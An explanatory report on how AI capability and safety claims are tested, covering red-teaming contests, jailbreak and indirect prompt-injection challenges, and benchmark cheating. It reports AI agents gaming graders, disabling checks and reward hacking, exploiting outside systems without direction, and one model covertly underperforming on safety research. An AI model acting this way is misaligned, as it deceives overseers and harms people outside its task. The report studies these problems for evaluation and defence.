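| RoboDuck (Theori) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

OpenHands is an open-source alternative to OpenAI's Codex. Systems using the same model solved between 29.6% and 59.2% of the tasks. Both general tools beat all three prize-winning systems, even though Atlantis could spend up to $20 per task and the others $5. The finalists had designed their systems around the weaker models of 2025, and some of the components they added may now hurt performance. The test covered only patching, so it doesn't show that the general tools would be better at finding flaws.

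Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, treat the planted flaws of AIxCC only as supporting evidence, because they study what AI has done to software not prepared for a test. Many of the results they report go well beyond those of the 2025 final. Independent firms assessed 1,752 findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, some in code that experts had examined for years, and confirmed 90.6% of them. By October 2026, a published harness built on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was producing reports on one company's software, and 94.5% of those reports proved true. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited unknown flaws in other organisations' systems, though nobody had directed them to attack those systems.

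DARPA had hoped that people would one day patch flaws almost as quickly as they find them. The finalists' systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, but maintainers still have to review, test and release it. In the disclosure records that Lbath and colleagues examined, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, and it has not noticeably shortened.

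## Live red-teaming events

Live red-teaming events test whether safeguards hold, whereas DARPA's contests tested whether AI systems could do a hard task. One verified successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard always holds. Failed attacks cannot prove that claim, but they can support a weaker one about how rarely attacks succeed.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

The rule of three quantifies the weaker claim. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large (−ln 0.05 is about 3). If the true success rate were higher than this, the chance of at least one success would be more than 95%. So after 300 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%.

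In a public challenge in February 2026, Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and a file of secrets, then invited readers of a technology forum to trick it into revealing the file (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of security instructions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reports a final count of 6,000 attempts, none successful. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.05%, or one attack in 2,000.

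That bound is probably much too low for a determined attacker, because the attempts did not meet the rule's assumptions, including independence. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If the 6,000 emails contained only 100 distinct ideas, the bound would be 3%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks can also be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more such attacks left agents easier to hijack.

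The chance of success also changed during the event. The assistant kept notes, began dismissing emails as attacks after a few hundred, and around the 500th wrote that it was probably facing a coordinated exercise. An assistant in ordinary use would not get that warning. A skilled attacker's chances tend to rise with repeated attempts, since each refusal is a hint about what to try next. Irarrázaval notes that most of the attacks were single attempts and thinks a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

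The bound also applies only to attacks like those already tried. Real attackers don't pick at random from past attempts. Once they find an attack that works, they can repeat and share it, and the success rate may jump from almost zero to well over half. Willison still advises against using such an assistant where one successful attack could do irreversible damage. The challenge supports the claim that a strong model with simple instructions can resist casual attackers, but whether it can resist skilled ones remains untested.

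### From DEF CON to an unpublished report

The main events differ a lot in size. They also count attempts and successes differently, so their success rates are not comparable.

| Event | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models named in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | About 15% | None of 8 |
| NIST exercise, October 2024 | About 40 | Not published | 139 new failures | No official report |
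| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | 4 participants passed every level | Yes |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, March–April 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million chats | 62,000 (3.5%) | 15 of 22 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 (3.2%) | All 13 |
| Irarrázaval's challenge, 2026 | About 2,000 | 6,000 | 0 | Yes |

*Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) describes the exercise at the 2023 DEF CON security conference as the first public assessment of its kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the developers whose models were involved, according to NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*. Participants attempted 21 challenges over two and a half days, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* (Business Wire).

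KQED reports that participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. The overall success rate therefore combines factual errors, which developers openly admit chatbots make, with broken security rules, which show that a safeguard has failed.

The exercise did not start from any developer's published claim. CyberScoop concluded that it exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, which is enough to refute a general claim that chatbots' safeguards always held. But the organisers hid the models' identities from participants and did not publish results by developer, so individual companies' claims remained untested. Staff of Cohere and Google, whose models were among those tested, helped write the report. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red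 Team Challenge* quotes a passage stating that the analysis was independent but that companies received the report in advance for review.

The following year's DEF CON challenge was much better suited to checking claims. As CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains, participants had to find flaws that the model card did not mention. A model card is the developer's published description of a model's intended uses and limitations, so a valid report showed that this description was incomplete.

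In October 2024, the US standards institute NIST ran a smaller exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had also helped organise the 2023 event. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to get past safeguards. NIST never published the report on the exercise. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025) and hints at a political reason by pointing to the date, January 2025, when the US administration changed.

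Without the report, outsiders can't tell how many attempts the 139 failures took, how serious they were, or whether anyone fixed them. To the public, developers' claims about those systems are therefore untested, though about 40 people know more.

### The agent contests

The largest contests take place on the Arena, a website run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute targeted agents with tools such as a database or a shopping account. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest's 44 simulated jobs, each with written rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep other patients' records private. Participants attacked by chatting with the agent or by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads while it works, such as a web page. They did not know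 which model they were attacking. An automated judge checked each attempt, and experts from the Institute heard appeals.

The implied claim was that an agent would obey its rules. Participants got all 22 models to break them on every type of forbidden behaviour, which refutes any claim that one of these agents always follows its rules. The results are more consistent with weaker claims, such as that the agents usually follow their rules. Gray Swan (2025) reports attack success rates from 1.47% of chats for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

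These low rates give little protection against a skilled person. The five best participants each achieved 924 different breaks, which is 21 times 44, so they probably broke every behaviour on every model that counted towards the ranking. When the organisers later replayed a selection of successful attacks, most agents broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their developers' request. Some entries were not-yet-released models, which may explain part of the secrecy. But anonymity also lets a developer hide a bad result, as it does on ForecastBench. The seven anonymous models ranked between 9th and 18th, behind all four of Anthropic's named models and four of OpenAI's six.

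The success rate also depends on the denominator. In Gray Swan's next large contest, held in late 2025, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of submissions. Both percentages are correct, so a developer could quote the lower one and a critic the higher one.

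That contest covered only indirect injection, and an attack counted only if the agent also hid the harm from its user. Participants again could not see the models' names, but this time the organisers published all 13. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. If its 12,000 or so attempts were spread evenly, the model resisted about 320 attacks in each of the other 24 scenarios, and by the rule of three the true success rate in each could still be as high as 0.9%.

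Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, but they can sometimes adapt to the agent's replies within a conversation, which participants could not do. The organisers also switched off most models' reasoning, so the results don't fully apply to the products customers use.

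The contest provides direct evidence that attacks are not independent. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer whose model has withstood thousands of attacks copied from weaker models has therefore learned little about what a strong attacker could do.

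Replaying old attacks is also the closest these contests came to retesting a fix. Of the stored attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This confirms an improvement against known attacks, but attacks designed for Gemini 3 Pro might succeed more often.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan planned new scenarios for each round. This keeps the test fresh, but it makes it hard to tell whether a lower attack success rate comes from better safeguards or harder scenarios.

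The largest round began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. The round targets agents in the harnesses that customers use, which should make its results more relevant to real products. Reflection AI says in its report that its Beam model is taking part, but entering does not show that the model is secure. Any claim about Beam's resistance in this round is untested until the results are out.

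Gray Swan sells testing and protection software, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to its *Latest News*. Alarming results help it sell protection, but embarrassing a customer could lose it business. Government institutes serve as judges and partners, which reduces the risk that these commercial interests bias the results, though staff from several of the tested developers co-authored the paper on the late-2025 contest.

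### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's public challenge started from an unusually specific claim about new filters for a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) introduced these filters, mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, and that an improved version was similarly robust in automated tests, where it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also warned that the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak.

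In an invited bounty programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get the prototype to answer ten questions. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened the improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

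Readers could have expected this from the rule of three. If every hour of attack had the same small chance of success, 3,000 hours without a success would still be consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The public spent about 3,700 hours and found one, or two counting the borderline case.

The live event confirmed Anthropic's cautious statement that some universal jailbreaks might get through. Many readers would have concluded from the bounty result that the filters could withstand thousands of hours of attack, and the event showed that this conclusion needs qualifying for the improved version. It would also have refuted a claim that nobody could get past the filters.

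Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks as failures, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's chart supports this objection. It shows 339 people passing the first level, the same as the total number of participants, so Anthropic may have counted as participants only people who had already got at least one forbidden answer.

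The demo was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. In normal use, Anthropic could also have responded to attacks as it spotted them, but it left the filters unchanged all week, so nobody retested a repaired version during the event. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced further, invitation-only testing of the filters on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.

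### Crowds and specialists

Anthropic's two tests put the public and invited attackers under different conditions. The public had two fewer questions to get through, received the grader's feedback, and attacked a different version, which refused fewer harmless requests. The results therefore don't show that the public succeeded where invited attackers had failed. None of these events allows a clean comparison between a crowd and a group of paid specialists, because none gave both the same system under the same conditions.

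In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, the ten best of nearly 2,000 participants produced at least 14% of all successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A crowd's main advantage may be that it reveals who these people are. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company hiring security specialists would probably have overlooked.

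Crowds also tend to go for easy targets. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that crowds with limited time concentrated on risks where they succeeded quickly, which can leave harder ones untested. Experts had more time and sometimes had access to models without safeguards. In 2025, Gray Swan offered prizes for the first break of each model and behaviour, which partly offset the preference for easy targets by rewarding people who try what nobody else has managed.

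Specialists may be gaining the advantage. Fredrikson said that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for defeating its biological safeguards into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Private tests can go deeper, but the public has to rely on the developer to report the findings.

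### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can find real problems, but they think treating it as an answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures regulators. They argue that exercises often have vague goals, that the choice of testers determines which risks get attention, and that no common standard governs what organisers must disclose. They reviewed six exercises, including DEF CON 2023, and only three had published examples of the harmful behaviour uncovered. They propose questions for organisers to answer, including which version of the model is being tested, what would count as success, and who is responsible for fixing the problems.

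Organisers have not answered this paper point by point, but they have defended public red-teaming more generally. Humane Intelligence's researchers concede that public red-teaming is not a substitute for other measures and that the DEF CON exercise covered only text, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told CyberScoop that the aim was to understand how a complex technology interacts with people. Gray Swan argues that large public contests find problems that internal testing misses.

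*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes the strongest case for live events. It argues that fixed security tests go out of date because real attackers keep adapting to each defence. A contest with live attackers is one of the few ways to measure how well a system withstands attacks that adapt.

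*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the separate question of whether these events protect the public or merely use it as a resource, and who decides what counts as bad behaviour by a model. Developers that receive the full set of attacks get valuable security research for the price of a modest prize fund. The late-2025 contest had a $40,000 prize pool, which works out to about $5 per successful attack.

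The criticism of vague goals fits DEF CON 2023 better than the later contests, which had written targets, fixed criteria for success and published rates. The criticism about disclosure is still justified, because seven models in 2025 were anonymous and the NIST report is unpublished. The later contests also do not establish who has to fix the problems. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models, but the contest rules described in its papers do not require them to repair a weakness or let the person who found it try again.

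## How events have been gamed

An entrant games an event by changing its score without changing the ability the event measures. Some methods broke a rule, but some of the most effective were allowed at the time.

### Extra submissions

Between annual contests, the organisers of ImageNet ran a test server that told entrants their error rate on 100,000 hidden pictures and limited them to two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015. The limit allowed one team just under 50 in that time. Baidu's team made more than 40 over five days in March.

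Baidu had announced an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). The organisers warned that extra submissions let a team pick its luckiest entry and tune its system to the test, but they didn't measure how much Baidu had gained. As a rough upper limit on the gain from luck, the best of 200 equally good entries would look about 0.18 percentage points better than it was if their errors were independent, since the standard error with 100,000 pictures is about 0.07 points. That is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. But Baidu's entries were probably very similar, which would make the gain from luck much smaller, and the benefit from tuning is unknown. The results therefore don't show whether Baidu's claim to have the best system was true.

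Ren Wu, the team's leader, told AIwire that the limit applied to each person, so the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. Wu admitted that the team had twice made more than ten in a week, which breaks the rule even on that reading. A per-person limit also would not explain why five people needed 30 accounts. Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry. In a letter to staff, Baidu (2015) conceded that the rules were somewhat ambiguous and that junior engineers had heard rumours of other organisations using several accounts. The organisers asked Baidu to make no submissions for 12 months, and the authors withdrew their paper that July.

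A limit on accounts is still easy to get around. In May 2026, a participant in a solar radiation prediction contest alleged in the forum thread *How to catch a cheater?* (2026) that eight accounts created on the same day had each used all ten daily submissions and had very similar, high scores. Nobody had confirmed the allegation, and the organisers were still reviewing entrants' code.

An entrant who can make enough submissions doesn't need a model. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes an attack on the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cancer screening. The contest's score depended on the exact probability an entrant gave to each answer. Whitehill chose the probabilities for a small batch of pictures so that each possible combination of true answers would produce a different score, used the score to identify the answers, and moved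 on to the next batch. Whitehill got a perfect score and placed fourth out of 848 without training a model.

The reliable remedy for entrants using extra accounts is to decide the final ranking on a second hidden test set, as Kaggle usually does. Extra accounts then gain an entrant little beyond a better public score.

### Stolen answers inside an entry

A second hidden set doesn't help if an entrant already has the answers to it. In a Kaggle contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, entrants had to predict how quickly pets would find a home. The team BestPetting scored 0.912 out of 1 and won the $10,000 top prize. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle, and hidden them in its code. Functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict"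 decoded the answers and swapped them in for the model's predictions.

Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had come sixth, discovered this nine months after the contest closed, while helping PetFinder.my put the winning systems to use. Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.43 without the stolen answers, which would have put it in roughly 100th place. (Vice also reports that the team swapped in an answer for only one pet in ten. That is hard to reconcile with the scores, because correcting a tenth of the predictions should close only about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score.)

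The team didn't dispute the finding. Pavel Pleskov, whom Kaggle held mainly responsible, apologised, promised to return the prize money and said the motive was Kaggle's ranking points, not the money. Kaggle banned Pleskov for life, and the software company H2O.ai, where Pleskov worked, cut ties.

Running the entry offline would not have prevented this, because the answers were inside the entry. Minixhofer proposed making winners publish their code. Kaggle's rules required winners to license their code as open source, but did not require them to show it to anyone except the hosts. The ARC Prize now has such a publication rule, which probably deters cheating more than it detects it, since BestPetting's code had already passed whatever review the hosts gave it. A prospective test would have been safer, because the answers would not yet have been on PetFinder.my's website.

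### Choosing which scores to publish

LM Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. (Gray Swan's red-teaming site of the same name is separate.) LM Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A model with three times its rival's strength should win 75% of the votes. On Arena's published scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64%.

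Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models unusually rarely.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under false names, see the scores, and publish only the model they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 such models from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard.

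Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result, as it does with any best-of-ten comparison. The estimates of how much vary widely:

| Source | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' simulation | Best of 10 variants | About 100 |
| The same simulation, later in the paper | Best of 20 variants | About 50 |
| Their live test of a small Cohere model | Two identical copies | 17 |
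| Their live test of a larger Cohere model | Two different versions | 38 |
| Arena's calculation | 50 variants, 3,000 votes | About 11 |

The simulation is the weakest evidence. The paper's two descriptions of it contradict each other, since more variants can't produce a smaller gain. Arena also pointed out in its reply that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, an amount Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily.

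Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069 in a test on Arena. Arena dismissed the test because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. The difference was noise, but four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

Arena's own figure seems about right if luck is the only factor. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the top scorer among 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena also argues, correctly, that this bias disappears as new votes come in after the release.

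But new votes don't remove real differences between the variants. If one of 27 variants writes in a style voters like, it will keep its advantage however many people vote. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps the developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting. Which description is better depends on whether voters' preferences are a good guide to a model's quality.

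The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had announced in March 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that multiple variants were allowed, which suggests that some developers had not understood this.

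Willison thought Arena's response missed the point. Arena stressed that it published a score only for the model the developer released, but that practice lets a developer test dozens of models and keep the other scores private.

### Unequal data and removed models

Private testing also gave developers data, because a model on Arena receives the questions that visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Another 8.9% went to models whose developers had also released their training code and data. (Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the site's contests, but the paper's two groups add up to nearly the same figure.)

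These questions are useful for training because some of them recur. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data, then compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged the models' answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site.

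| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena replied that a fixed set of questions marked by an AI judge is not the same as its live votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can improve a model's performance on Arena-style questions, but not how many points a developer would gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues could not show that any particular developer had trained on the data to raise its leaderboard score.

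The third complaint was that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking even among the models that remain. If visitors mostly ask about general knowledge when Arena retires a model and later switch to programming, the model's old results still count towards its rivals' scores but no longer reflect what visitors ask. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking. But Arena had removed 80% of closed models and 88% of open-weight ones, so the bias against open models was smaller than the total number of removals suggests.

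### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta said an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it second. Meta released a different version for people to download.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd when Arena tested it. The Decoder cautions that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal, but a fall of 30 places is hard to attribute to chance.

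Meta replied that it experiments with many kinds of variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental, but had not warned that the result did not apply to the model on offer. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

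The evidence confirms Meta's literal claim about the experimental version but refutes what most readers took from it, that the new Maverick was the second-best model on Arena. The case also bears on the argument about private testing, because it shows that length and formatting can make a model much more popular with voters than a closely related one. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the other 26 variants scored, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the advantage came from tuning one model and how much from choosing among many.

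### Arena's rules since then

Singh and colleagues had asked for five changes: a ban on withdrawing scores, a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time, equal removal rates for open and closed models, fairer sampling, and a full list of removed models. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) included several new safeguards:

- A developer that puts a model on Arena ahead of its general release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If it turns out to differ, Arena removes it until it can test the public version.
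- A score based on votes from before the release counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in.
- Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

The rules still let a developer test several private variants, subject to capacity but with no fixed limit, and Arena still sends those results only to the developer. Arena adopted the list of removed models but not the ban on withdrawing scores. The new rules would probably have stopped Meta from presenting the experimental Maverick as it did, but they would not have revealed the other 26 variants.

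Arena now publishes many of its own corrections. In May 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported that in one new type of contest, voters favoured whichever model appeared on the left, as well as models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added terms to its statistical model to remove both effects.

In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed performance analyses to developers and other companies, and by June 2026 its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. In its announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. That month it also launched a ranking of how often agents take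 unauthorised actions, misattribute information or falsely report that they have finished a task.

Arena earns part of its money from the developers it ranks, so its neutrality is open to question. No evidence has emerged that these payments affect the rankings. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, which outsiders can use to check the calculation, but they can't tell which private tests came before a published score.

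### Agents that exploit the grader

People gamed the events in all of these cases, but AI agents have since begun to do it themselves, so a developer can publish an inflated score without knowing it is inflated.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, described two forms of this in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025). In "solution contamination", an agent finds the answer during the test. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. CAISI found examples of both in records of its own tests. Some agents looked up published solutions to hacking exercises. On programming tasks, agents downloaded newer versions of the software that already contained the fix, or disabled the checks that would have exposed the bug. On some hacking tasks, an agent crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified flaw. Counting those crashes as successes would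 make a model look more dangerous than it is, so such errors don't always favour the developer.

How often models game their scores depends heavily on the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of runs on a larger set of general software tasks. The model could see the scoring code on the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference. In one run, o3 found the correct answer the grader had already computed, then submitted it.

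A badly written grader can reward an agent that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Some of the requests were impossible to fulfil, and for those the grader accepted any run that left the booking database unchanged. In *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Wang, Mang and colleagues at Berkeley built an agent to look for such flaws in eight well-known benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on most of them without solving the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only a short file that made every check report success.

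The Berkeley audit shows that scores can be obtained this way, but not that any developer's published score was. CAISI and METR ran the models themselves, so their findings don't show how much the developers' own figures were inflated. To find out, someone would have to read the full records of the developers' runs, which developers rarely publish.

Most of the remedies are good engineering, such as running the grader on a separate machine, removing the answers from the test environment and cutting off web access. Zhu and colleagues turned such precautions into a checklist. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. Contests marked by experts are less vulnerable, since a mathematician won't accept a proof just because a file lists it as correct.

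### Scores that are too low

A test can wrongly support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model scores too low, either because of weak elicitation or because it holds back. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when matched coding tasks were framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was underperforming, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

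Models also often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Neither report shows that a model has deliberately failed a public event, and a model can suspect a test without underperforming on it. But public events are unusually easy to recognise because they have published rules and familiar formats, and a live red-teaming contest sends a model thousands of attacks in a few weeks. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would make a safeguard look stronger than it is, and one that hides an ability would appear to support its developer's claim that the ability is absent.

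Outsiders can copy part of OpenAI's method with only ordinary access to a model, by giving it the same task under two descriptions and comparing the results. This detects a model that holds back under one description, but not one that holds back equally under both. The second case matters most when checking a claim that the model lacks the ability altogether.

### Which remedies have worked

The remedies with the best record don't rely on anyone's honesty. A final ranking on unseen data removes most of the benefit of extra submissions, and new votes on Arena gradually correct a lucky score. Anyone could download Maverick's weights, so tests of the released model exposed the gap between the two versions within days. A volunteer caught BestPetting only because they were reading its code for an unrelated reason.

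An organiser has to trust the developer much more when a model is closed. The organiser can test the service that customers buy, but can't inspect the weights to confirm that they match those of an earlier entry. It could send both versions the same questions and compare the pattern of their answers. This should reveal a difference as large as the one between the two Mavericks, but it might miss a small adjustment. The developer can also change the model later without changing its name.

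An organiser cannot find out by testing how many variants a developer tried on its own computers, whether it trained on questions collected from earlier events, or whether it kept questions it had promised to delete. Arena could immediately disclose the private tests that took place on its site, but it cannot know what the developer did elsewhere. Unless the developer lets someone inspect its records, the only evidence of that is a written promise.

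## Testing programmes that already run regularly

NIST, the US standards institute, has tested face recognition software since 2000 and relies far less on developers' promises than most AI contests do. Vendors hand over working software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the vendors have never seen. As NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) explains, the programme runs continuously. By 2026 vendors had submitted more than 350 algorithms to its test of whether two photographs show the same person, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site.

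### How NIST tests face recognition

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, set out the procedure:

1. The developer adapts its software to NIST's interface and sends it in with the trained model included.
2. NIST runs the software on validation images and checks that the output is identical to what the developer gets on its own machine.
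3. NIST times the software and stops the test if it is too slow.
4. NIST runs the full test on sealed images. The software may not learn from them or contact any server. If it tries to make contact, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.
5. NIST publishes the results, and updates the comparison with rivals whenever a new algorithm finishes.

The second step prevents most arguments about harnesses. If a vendor's software gives the same output on both machines, the vendor can't easily complain afterwards that NIST ran it badly, as OpenAI did about ARC Prize. Vendors also can't hide a bad result, because NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entry.

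Each developer may submit once every four months, a limit that Grother and colleagues say is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save computing. ImageNet's server, which Baidu's team overused, allowed about 35 submissions in the same period. NIST's image collections are also very large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that NIST's demographic tests use over a million pairs of photographs to measure missed matches and over a billion pairs to measure false ones. Overfitting is very unlikely with that many private images.

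### What the tests showed about vendors' claims

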